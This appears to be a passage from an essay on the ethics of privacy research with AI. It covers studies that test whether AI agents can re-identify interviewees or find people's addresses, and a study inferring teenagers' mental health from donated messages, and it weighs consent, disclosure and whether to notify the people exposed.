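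Neither option works for every question. To find out whether Anthropic's published interviews were safe, Wen and Li had to try to identify the people in them. They could not ask the interviewees for permission first because the experiment was to find out who they were. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, a correct identification probably infringes the interviewee's right to privacy even if the researchers never reveal it. The best justification is that the interviews were already online, where anyone with an AI agent could try the same thing, and that a warning could protect the interviewees and others like them. This justifies trying to measure the risk, but not keeping a list of names afterward or publishing a method that a stalker could copy.

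Keeping data secure resolves only part of the moral problem. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) studied whether language models can infer young people's mental health from private messages donated by participants. The researchers removed identifying details, restricted access and ran the models on their own systems, so no messages went to an outside company. They acknowledge that these protections don't settle which inferences anyone should draw. A model might correctly infer something a teenager never disclosed, or make a plausible judgement about her state of mind that the messages don't support. Private conversations also contain other people's words, and the participant who donates them can't fully consent on those people's behalf.

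Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the people they expose. The team that extracted New York Times employees' addresses emailed one of the employees, White, who could then object and write about it. Telling him gave back some of the control he had lost in the test. Telling someone whom an agent had only guessed to be an interviewee would be harder to justify, because if the guess were wrong, the message could give a stranger clues to the real interviewee's identity.
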